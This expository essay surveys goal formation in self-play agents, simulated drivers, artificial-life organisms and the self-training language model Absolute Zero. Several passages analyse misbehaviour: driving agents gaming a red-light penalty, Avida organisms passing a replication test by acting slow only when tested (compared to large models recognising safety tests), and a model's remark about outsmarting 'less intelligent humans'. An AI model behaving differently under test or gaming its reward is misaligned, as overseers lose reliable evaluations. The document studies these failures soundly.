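*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, DeepMind's large space of generated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games. Whereas a hide-and-seek agent always has the same goal, an XLand agent receives a description of its current goal, such as being near a particular object, as part of its input. Because the goal changes from game to game, an agent can earn reward consistently only by using the description. An operator can then redirect a trained agent by changing the description, without retraining it.

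The agents learned without human demonstrations and could do many kinds of unfamiliar tasks. They failed completely on only a small percentage of the test tasks, and people could not do those either. AdA followed in 2023, trained in a later version of the same environment.

This gives people direct control over an agent's goal, but only within limits they set earlier. The simulator must be able to check whether the agent has achieved the goal, so people must first define the objects and relations that goals can mention. The agent could also misread a description. If red objects were always large during training, an agent told to approach something red might look for something large, for the same reason that the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level.

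### Why cooperation is different

In two-player games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge towards a strategy that won't lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. An agent with such a strategy doesn't need to know how people usually play.

This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they crash. Two agents that always keep left earn the full reward, as do two that always keep right. Self-play will settle on one of these conventions, but the reward doesn't favour either, and an agent that has learned to keep left will crash into people who keep right. More training doesn't help, because the agent already earns the highest possible reward when it plays with copies of itself.

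The board game Diplomacy provides a thorough test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Players can rarely make progress alone, so they have to guess what potential allies will do. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves.

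Earlier Diplomacy agents relied on human games for training. In *No Press Diplomacy*, for example, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) then trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*.

The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, which removes the need for allies. DORA was clearly superhuman, winning 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players. An agent trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses still beat it about 90% of the time.

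In the seven-player game, by contrast, DORA played very well among its own copies but slightly below average among agents that played more like people. An agent as good as its opponents should score about 14.3%, or one seventh of the points. A single DORA agent scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, which was stronger than DipNet and also relied on human games. When the researchers reversed the numbers, a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORA agents.

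Another test makes it less likely that this result simply reflects different strengths and weaknesses in the two agents. The researchers trained DORA again with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training. When one agent from either run played against six from the other, it scored between 3% and 8%. The two runs used the same rules, reward and algorithm but learned incompatible ways of playing.

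### Keeping an agent close to human play

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) repaired much of this problem in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They trained a network to imitate human players and called its policy τ the anchor. Their new agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play but lost some reward for moving away from the anchor. Each simulated player maximized

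u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected score of policy π and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows quickly if π often chooses moves that people almost never make. The best policy under this objective gives each move a probability proportional to

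τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ),

so it depends both on how often people choose the move and on how well the move scores.

Suppose France and Germany can attack a neighbour from the north or the south. People attack from the north 90% of the time, but in self-play the northern attack is worth 0.50 and the southern attack 0.52. Without a penalty, the agent always attacks from the south.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Value of the southern attack | How often the agent attacks from the north |
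|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | Almost never |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 31% |

The advantage of 0.02 exists only with partners who also expect a southern attack. A human ally would probably send support to the north, and the southern attack would fail. A penalty of 0.1 makes the agent follow the human convention when the difference is this small. If the southern attack is worth 0.80, the agent mostly chooses it despite the penalty. The anchor therefore determines the choice between moves of similar value, but the agent can still improve on human play where there is much to gain.

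Diplodocus draws a value of λ for each simulated player from a set, so the agent trains with some partners who play much like people and others who mostly play for the best score. In tournament games, it models its opponents as a similar mixture. After the first turn, however, it plays with a very small λ itself, so it uses human data mainly to anticipate other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in 200 anonymous games, each with one agent and six people. The table gives each agent's rank among the 43 participants, both people and agents, who played at least five games.

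| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |
| BRBot | Trained to do well against an imitation of human players | 23% | 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |

Each of these averages has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament is good evidence that human data helped, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the performance of Diplodocus from that of BRBot or the best people.

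Three expert players also reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like as an ally. One thought that DORA failed to account for human vindictiveness, and another complained that it attacked too many players at once. But they also noticed plain tactical blunders, so unfamiliar conventions probably explain only part of DORA's low score.

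The researchers also tried an apparently simpler remedy, starting self-play from a network that already imitated people and applying no penalty. In games among many different agents, the resulting agent scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. The agent without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. The penalty applied throughout training, but the starting weights gave only temporary control here, much as RL weakened the influence of earlier text on language models.

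### Hanabi and the problem of private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited number of hints, each naming only a colour or a number, so experienced players agree on extra meanings. A hint about a red card might mean "play this card now". Two copies of an agent could use the same hint to mean "discard your oldest card" and score equally well.

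Earlier studies that Bakhtin and colleagues cite found that agents trained from scratch by simple forms of self-play do poorly in Hanabi with human or human-like partners. All the players share a single score, so their goals can't conflict. They do poorly because the agent and its partner can't interpret each other's hints.

Some researchers have tried to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners in such games without any human data. Bakhtin and colleagues report some success in simplified settings, but not in large games where agents have to compete and cooperate with people.

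An agent that invents its own language has no reason to invent English, so a model that starts with English has an advantage in working with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) found that self-play in a cooperative negotiation game raised a language model's score with human partners from 4.6 to 11.6.

### Human-like driving without human drivers

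The strongest counterexample comes from driving, which is full of conventions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes an agent trained at Apple without any human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users on a map and gave each a destination. The same network controlled all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving.

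The trained agent outperformed the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recorded traffic from real roads. It learned to merge, drive through crowded roundabouts and turn around when an accident blocked its way. With settings that favoured safety, simulated vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the agent scored 0.62, higher than several models trained on human driving.

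This result is consistent with the experience with Diplomacy, because people had written many of the conventions into Gigaflow's rewards. Agents earned reward for reaching their destinations, staying near the middle of the lane and facing the right way. They lost reward for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and moving abruptly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms that someone had to tune individually. Both descriptions are reasonable, since nine terms are few compared with a traffic code but several of them are traffic rules.

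The simulator's maps contained other conventions, including lanes with a direction of travel, stop lines and traffic lights. The agents also trained with varied partners, because each agent had its own randomly chosen weights on the terms of the reward. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent could observe another's weights, so they all had to learn to cope with unpredictable drivers.

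The network received its reward weights as an input, so operators could control it by changing them, much as XLand's goal descriptions allowed. Lowering the weight on red lights made the same trained network more likely to run them. Someone still has to choose the setting, and even benchmarks differ on it. One penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car, while another ignores red lights.

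### Which traffic rules emerge

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and their work helps distinguish the rules that people wrote into the reward from those that agents discover. They used a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use their system. Their reward resembled Gigaflow's but included nothing for yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians. They then observed how the agent behaved in constructed situations.

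| Human rule | Support in the reward or the map | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to a position in the lane | Direct reward | Stayed close to the rewarded position |
| Turn from the correct lane | No specific reward, but lanes and route points on the map | Turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases |
| Stop at red lights | A penalty for crossing the stop line | Sometimes avoided the line by using the oncoming lane |
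| Give way to traffic on the main road | A visible stop line, but no reward | The car on the side road gave way in 41% of cases |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | None | Stopped in 39% of cases |

The agents never collided in the 63 tests where one car approached from a main road and another from a side road. They had learned to avoid each other, but not the human rule about who goes first. Either order works as long as both drivers expect it, just as driving on either the left or the right does. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one test, so the agents apparently attached almost no meaning to them.

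The red-light failure was a case of specification gaming. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line on the wrong side of the road. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations on a benchmark and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the others occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training reward.

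Scale complicates the comparison with Gigaflow. The Tartu network had about a tenth as many weights, trained on 57 years of driving, and scored much worse on the benchmarks. Larger networks and longer training might improve its behaviour. Sisask and colleagues don't know why Gigaflow's agents ran so few red lights under a penalty that seems to have been similar. But greater skill alone would not teach an agent which car should wait at a stop line if the reward is the same whichever car goes first.

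Sisask and colleagues propose adding a reward term that penalizes a car for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane it uses. They haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded, so for rules like this they suggest adding human driving data.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested that idea with a much simpler reward. An agent earned +1 for reaching its destination, lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and otherwise earned nothing. An agent trained on this reward could in principle drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

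The researchers trained a small network to imitate human drivers and used it as an anchor, much as in Diplomacy. During self-play, the driving agent lost reward for giving low probability to actions to which the anchor gave high probability. The researchers then put each trained agent in recorded traffic, where every other road user repeated what a real person had done.

| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
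|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the agent's fault | 2.1% of tests | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% of tests | 1.4% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the agent's collisions with recorded human traffic by about two thirds, although the agent left the road more often. More data helped little, and a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of tests, more than twice the rate of the agent with 30 minutes. The anchored agent's collisions were also less severe. In a separate comparison, 2% of them involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

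The recorded drivers could not react to the agent, so these tests measure only part of what cooperation with people requires. On the 200 hardest scenarios, even the anchored agents caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of tests. The agent trained by "self-play alone" also used some human data, because its starting positions and destinations came from records of real traffic.

Other developers of driving systems have reached similar conclusions. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and it anchors the agent to a large model of human driving. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes its own self-play as anchored in real driving. The company also uses a separate program to check the learned system's proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one. This check limits the agent's actions without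 changing the goals it has learned.

### Where the reward leaves the choice open

In all these systems, the agents broadly pursued what the reward favoured. DORA played for supply centres, and the Tartu agent drove to its destination. Developers had just as much control over the goal without human examples, at least where people could write down what counts as success and the agent kept meeting opponents or situations that exposed its mistakes. They had less control over how the agent treated others while pursuing that goal, except where a rule, a reward term or an anchor replaced the missing examples.

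Some of these norms are undetermined because several conventions earn the same reward. Developers can detect this without human data by training the same agent twice and pairing the two resulting agents, as the two runs of DORA show. If agents from separate runs can't cooperate, the reward allows more than one convention. The test doesn't show which convention people use, but Cornelisse and colleagues' result suggests that a small sample of human behaviour may be enough to identify it.

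Other norms conflict with the reward, and pairing agents from two training runs would not reveal that they break these norms. Most RL algorithms give less weight to later rewards, so they favour speed even if nobody intended that. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, agents trained by self-play alone took an average of 38 time steps to finish a trip, while anchored agents took 64. Separately trained agents would probably all learn to rush and would work well together, so their developers would notice the problem only by comparing them with people.

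## Goals in artificial life and evolved agents

The game players and simulated drivers trained by self-play all learned from rewards that people wrote. In artificial life without a stated objective, any goals the organisms pursue have evolved, and the designers influenced them only indirectly.

### Selection rules and organisms' goals

A selection rule acts on a population, whether or not any organism knows about it, while a goal belongs to a single organism. The human taste for sugar shows how far the two can differ. It spread among our ancestors because sweet foods supplied energy, which was scarce. People who sought sugar also tended to survive and have children, so selection favored a desire for sugar just as it would have favored a desire for descendants. Now that sweets are cheap, seeking sugar no longer reliably helps people survive and have children, but many still seek it even when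 it harms their health. Sugar is a proxy goal in the same sense as the door in the parcel robot's room.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman write in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, and that birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. They regard this gap between what people desire and what helps them survive and reproduce as partly fortunate, since it also left people free to pursue ends such as justice.

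### How far the comparison with trained networks goes

Human goals formed in two steps. Evolution selected genes that build a brain with innate rewards, such as the pleasure of sweetness, and each brain then learned from those rewards over a lifetime. Innate rewards can depart from what evolution selected for, as with sugar, and learned goals can depart from the innate rewards, as when people refuse an addictive drug. An ordinary RL agent goes through only the second step, because people write its reward. The comparison with sugar therefore fits best where an outer process selects among agents that also learn.

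Evolution also gets much less information from each life than training gets from each example. Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that David Ackley, a computer scientist who built some of the first evolving simulations, was looking for the least informative teacher possible and settled on death. Death doesn't show which gene was at fault, whereas a training algorithm for neural networks calculates a separate adjustment for every weight.

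A trained network also keeps what it has learned, while animals don't pass on their learning through their genes. Ackley and his colleague Michael Littman tested how much this matters with about a million simulated individuals, each a piece of code for solving a problem. In one run, offspring inherited the code their parent was born with, and in the other they inherited the code as modified during the parent's life. On complicated problems, the second run found solutions almost twice as good. Training a network resembles the second run, so it should correct a wrong goal faster than natural selection would.

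Faster correction helps only if some training situation exposes the mistake, and none did for the CoinRun agent. Developers, unlike evolution, can anticipate such a situation and add it to training. Biology therefore provides a clear case of a process that selects strongly for one outcome and produces agents that pursue another, but little evidence about how often this will happen in a network that people train and test.

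### Agents that inherited their own reward

In 1991, Ackley and Littman published an experiment in which researchers could inspect both the selection rule and the organisms' goals. Their simulated world contained walls, carnivores, plants to eat and trees for shelter. An organism died when it ran out of energy or health, and the experimenters gave it no rewards.

Each organism inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the organism sensed into a movement, and it changed as the organism learned. The evaluation network turned the same information into a single number rating the organism's current situation, and it stayed fixed for life. A rise in that number served as a reward, so each organism's genes specified its reward function.

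The original paper omits the learning rates and other details needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and specified it fully. In their version, an organism senses the nearest object of each type within four squares in each direction, along with its own health and energy. Its reward at each step is

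r = E(now) − E(one step earlier),

where E is the output of the evaluation network. A positive r makes the last move more likely in future, and a negative r makes it less likely.

Suppose an organism sees a plant four squares away, which produces a signal of 0.5. One step closer, the signal rises to about 0.67. If the inherited weight on plants is positive, the evaluation rises too and the organism learns to approach plants, but if the weight is negative, the evaluation falls and the organism learns to avoid its food. An organism with a positive weight on carnivores will learn to walk towards them. Even the energy gained from a meal counts as a reward only if the evaluation network gives energy a positive weight. Selection acts on these weights only indirectly, by removing organisms whose rewards taught them behavior that led them to starve or get eaten.

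In the original experiment, populations that both evolved and learned survived much longer than the others, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. In populations that survived for millions of steps, organisms at first had to learn during their lives that plants were worth approaching. Over many generations this learned behaviour became innate, a process known as the Baldwin effect.

Once organisms behaved well from birth, their survival depended less on their evaluation networks. Mutations could then damage those networks without selection removing them, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. For example, an organism born with a strong tendency to flee from carnivores could survive with an evaluation network that rated carnivores as good, as long as it met too few of them to unlearn the tendency. Its behaviour would look safe, and only further learning would reveal the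 goal it had inherited. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different things.

Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests, so the size of these effects is unknown. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials for each type of organism and measured how long the population lasted, stopping each trial at 2,000 steps.

| Type of organism | Average survival of the population, in steps |
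|---|---|
| Evolved and learned | 1,075 |
| Learned, but inherited nothing | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Moved at random | 864 |
| Evolved, but did not learn | 837 |

Inheritance increased the survival of organisms that could learn by only about 6%. Organisms that evolved without learning did worse than organisms that moved at random, so 2,000 steps were probably too few for selection to have much effect. The trials confirm the original ranking of learning above evolution, but they were too short to test the Baldwin effect or shielding.

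Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo saw a larger effect when they replaced both neural networks with short lists of flexible if-then rules. Populations that evolved and learned then lasted 1,277 steps on average. Rule-based organisms that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,149, longer than neural-network organisms that both evolved and learned. The rules might also make an organism's goals easier to read, but the researchers left that for later work.

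Ackley also tried to improve evolved organisms by hand. He noticed that they ignored some of the resources in their world, so he edited their genes to make them use those resources. According to *Out of Control*, the edited organisms did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. He had full access to the genes and a clear aim, but he did not foresee the effect on the population.

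### The best reward for a given measure of fitness

An evolved reward may differ from fitness because selection has not yet had time to correct it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that the two can differ even when the search for a reward has gone as far as it can. Their definition starts with a learning agent A, a set of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life. The optimal reward function is

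r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h),

where h is the history of agent A learning in one of those environments with reward r. The agent never sees F. It learns from r, and r is good only to the extent that it leads the agent to a life with high fitness.

In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking did not add to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at every step. The food and water were in different corners from one life to the next, so the agent had to learn where to go.

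Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers its reward by another 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness also penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty was critical. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank more often and ate too little.

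If only eating is rewarded, the agent has no immediate reason to drink. It has to learn from experience that drinking at one end of the grid leads to a meal many steps later. With unlimited time it should learn this, because the learning algorithm eventually finds the best behaviour for any reward. The extra reward for drinking helps because the agent learns slowly and its life is finite. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's weaknesses as well as what the designer wants, and a faster learner might need less help.

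This help leaves the agent with a goal of its own. If the food disappeared, the agent would still learn to drink, although drinking would no longer add to its fitness. The researchers observed something similar in a second experiment, in which agents lived among boxes that were empty for the first 10,000 steps of their lives and contained food for the next 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry agent than a closed one. Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes during the empty period, so they could collect food as soon as it appeared. Anyone who saw only the first half of such a life would conclude that the agent's goal was to open boxes, which is partly correct.

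The researchers found both rewards by checking every candidate in a small set. Their results show what selection would favour if it searched thoroughly, but real evolution might stop at a worse reward. The results also show that a designer can have good reason to give an agent a reward that differs from the outcome the designer cares about. However, the agent may keep pursuing the substitute after it stops being useful.

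### Unexpected ways to satisfy a selection rule

Organisms with no learned goals can still frustrate the people who wrote their selection rule. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of researchers' accounts of such surprises. There are examples in Tierra and Avida, two of the best-known artificial life worlds.

*Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems* (Adami, 1995) describes Tierra as a population of self-replicating segments of computer code, which change through random mutation. The biologist Tom Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions and copied itself into free memory. The programs shared one memory and took turns on the processor. When memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs. Programs that copied themselves faster became more common, although nothing in Tierra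 scored them.

Mutation soon produced programs of about 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying themselves. They survived because Tierra allowed a program to run instructions stored in its neighbours, so a short program could copy itself using a neighbour's code. It also finished sooner because it had fewer instructions to copy. These parasites could not reproduce without hosts, so they became rarer when their hosts did. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others became hyperparasites, which took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used that time to copy themselves.

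Ray's rule favoured programs that got copied, and parasites satisfied it completely. They were unexpected only because people assume that a self-copying program will contain its own copying code. Adami found that Tierra's populations adapt in sudden jumps, at a rate that depends on settings such as mutation rate and population size. A designer can change those settings to speed up or slow down evolution, but doing so does not by itself rule out parasites.

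Avida's organisms are also self-copying programs, and they can copy themselves faster by performing certain computations. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study evolution without any increase in replication speed. As a safeguard, his system placed each new mutant alone in a test environment, measured how fast it replicated, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

Replication speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs, while the main world gave them varying ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, and then replicated quickly in the main world.

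Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main world, which removed the cue. This helped, but speeds continued to rise. Some organisms used the random inputs to decide whether to perform the computations that made them faster. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test and could still benefit from them afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring replication in the main world and deleting any organism that became faster than its ancestors.

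None of these organisms had a concept of a test, although people often say they "played dead". The test deleted random mutants that replicated quickly during it and kept those that happened to stop. Over generations, this selection produced the same behaviour that deliberate concealment would. If a system behaves well under test and badly in use, its developer therefore can't infer that it intended to deceive anyone, but the test has failed whether or not it did.

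Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes that researchers remembered and contributed because they were surprising. The collection leaves out the many runs in which a selection rule worked as its designer expected, so it can't be used to estimate how often selection rules fail. It is good evidence that they can fail, because in many cases the researchers traced the exact mechanism.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

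Other systems have no measure of fitness. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), agents receive no reward and have only an energy level, which depends on the resources they consume. They reproduce as long as they keep their energy within a reasonable range, and they die if it falls too low. The designers still decided how much energy an agent needs to reproduce.

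Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed even that condition in *Computational Life*. They filled a memory with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, with every byte chosen at random, in a minimal programming language whose instructions can move and copy bytes. The system repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as a single program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again:

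A + B → run(AB) → A′ + B′.

At first almost nothing happened, because most random bytes are not meaningful instructions. In about 40% of runs, however, a program that copied itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds. If S is such a program and F is any other, the exchange becomes

S + F → S + S.

Copies of S then quickly spread through the memory, and variants began to compete. This happened even when the researchers switched off random mutation, since the programs changed one another whenever they ran. The design of the world still mattered. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, another simple language, although a person can write one in it.

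These programs probably do not have goals in the behavioural sense. S overwrites almost any partner, so it can still copy itself when its partner changes. But it follows a fixed routine and has no other way to reproduce if something blocks that routine. Treating replication as its goal adds no predictions to those we could make from its instructions. Replicators also occupy all the memory they can reach, but without the planning that would lead a capable agent to seek resources.

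In that sense, Ackley and Littman's organisms have simple goals. Each has a fixed standard of what is good and changes its behaviour to meet it. The Avida organisms fall between these cases, because their behaviour depended on their surroundings but they did not search for new ways to replicate. Self-copying alone therefore does not give a system a goal. A designer who builds a world without learning organisms may get vigorous evolution without producing anything that has goals to control.

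### Evolution with a language model as the source of variation

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI used a language model instead of random mutation to evolve programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs share one memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model wrote and modified programs, and the system searched for one that could defeat the winners of all earlier rounds. That program then joined the opponents, so the standard for success kept changing although the rules stayed the same.

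Over many rounds, the Core War programs got better at beating human-written opponents they had never met during the search. Programs from independent runs also came to behave more alike, though their code remained different. The two runs of the Diplomacy agent DORA, by contrast, settled on incompatible conventions. Conventions matter less in Core War, because a program that is hard to destroy has an advantage against almost any opponent.

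If this pattern holds elsewhere, developers could predict the general character of what competitive evolution produces, but not its details. That character may be undesirable, since the strategies that converged in Core War were ways of surviving and destroying rivals. The experiment also relies more on human data than Tierra did. The language model's weights did not change during the search, but it had learned to program from text and code that people wrote, and this influenced which variants it generated.

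### From small organisms to large networks

These systems are most useful for refuting general claims, because a single counterexample is enough. The box-opening agents contradict the claim that strong selection for an outcome will produce agents that pursue that outcome. The organisms in Avida contradict the claim that only a system capable of deceit will behave differently when tested. Neither case depends on a large network, so researchers can learn from them now.

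Whether a mechanism seen in artificial life also occurs in large models depends on what it requires. The Avida failure requires varied candidates, a test that eliminates some of them, and a difference between the test and ordinary use that the candidates can detect. Developers of large models create similar conditions if they repeatedly train against the same safety test or discard every version that fails it. The selection pressure is weak if they choose among only a few finished versions, but much stronger if they use the test result as a reward, because training then adjusts the weights towards whatever passes. A large model can also recognize a test in ways that no Avida organism could, for example by reading the instructions.

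The comparison with shielding is more speculative. Shielding arose because selection acted on behaviour, and innate behaviour had made the inherited reward nearly irrelevant. A large network whose habits already earn full reward might likewise keep a poor internal estimate of value, which would affect its behaviour only when the habits fail or learning resumes. The evidence for shielding comes from a few very long runs in one small world, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo could not check it in their short trials.

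The content of evolved goals transfers least to large AI models. Organisms that lived among plants and carnivores evolved to value plants, but a model trained on human text or software tasks will face different pressures. It will also start with far more complicated tendencies than a 64-byte program or a network of a few dozen weights. Researchers could read an organism's goal directly from its evaluation network, and Singh and colleagues could compare every reward in their set. Neither is possible for a network with billions of weights, where even locating a goal is a research problem.

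Small systems are also much easier to correct. When Ofria's safeguard failed, he could change it and rerun the population as many times as he needed, and the organisms could do no harm outside the simulation. His final remedy was to measure behaviour in the main world instead of in a separate test. Doing the same with a large model would mean watching it in actual use, where some of its mistakes may do damage before anyone sees them.

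## Language models that set their own tasks or rewrite their own code

A language model that trains on its own tasks starts with whatever values it learned from human text, unlike the organisms in artificial life, which started with random weights or a few lines of code. Tice et al. and OpenAI found that the influence of pretraining text can outlast some kinds of later training and fade during others. In the systems below, the model generates much of its later training material itself, and developers see that material only afterwards, if at all.

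### How Absolute Zero works

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both a proposer, which writes short programming problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Both roles use the same weights, so every update affects both.

Each problem is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees some of these and works out the rest. In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on examples it hasn't seen.

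For a deduction or abduction problem, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different, then produces a program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program on that input. The system rejects the proposal if the code crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the interpreter's output becomes part of the answer key, so no person has to supply one. The solver attempts the problem, the interpreter checks its answers, and RL updates the weights using the rewards of both roles. Valid problems go into a store that supplies examples for later rounds. The only program people wrote to start the process returns its input unchanged.

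The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. It loses 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward for a valid problem depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, s is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If six succeed, it earns 0.25, and if all or none succeed, it earns nothing. The proposer earns the most, 0.875, when exactly one attempt succeeds. The formula therefore favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

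Chance softens this preference, because a very hard problem often yields no successes at all. If the solver has probability p of success on each of n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.47 for a problem the solver gets right 10% of the time and 0.65, close to the maximum, for one it gets right 25% of the time.

Like the regret-seeking adversary in the maze experiments, this reward steers training towards tasks the learner can't yet do reliably. Both of the model's rewards concern only programming. They include no term for honesty or harm, so they don't protect the values the model started with. People still chose the programming language, the forbidden packages, the three kinds of problem and the proposer's instructions.

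### Gains in mathematics and coding

The best-known version started from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-weight open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programming problems. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable earlier model, which had trained on 57,000 selected problems. The method helped larger models more. It added 5.7 points to a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 points to one with 14 billion.

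In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the solver as usual but left the proposer untrained, giving it instructions but no reward. A 7-billion-weight model still improved by 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 when both roles were trained. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on learning to set better problems. The model could already write useful ones because it had been pretrained on so much human code.

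### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of one training run, a model based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning while creating a new problem. It wrote that the function should be ludicrously convoluted and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and cite it as a reason for oversight.

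The model was acting as the proposer, with instructions to write a problem that requires deep reasoning and has a hard-to-predict answer, as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject". Its aim of outsmarting the solver nearly restates those instructions. The model added the scorn for "less intelligent humans" itself, but such scorn is a cliché of the science fiction in its pretraining text.

Zhao and colleagues mention several such passages but print only this one and don't give a count. It shows that the trained model could produce such a remark, but not that training made the remark more likely or that the model would act on it. Giving the original Llama the same instructions a few thousand times would provide a baseline. The model that produced the remark also wasn't especially capable, since the Llama version gained only 3.2 points from the method.

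### Who checks the answers in later methods

Absolute Zero checks answers unusually reliably, because a Python interpreter computes the correct answer regardless of what the model writes. Its successors extend the idea to tasks that have no comparably reliable check.

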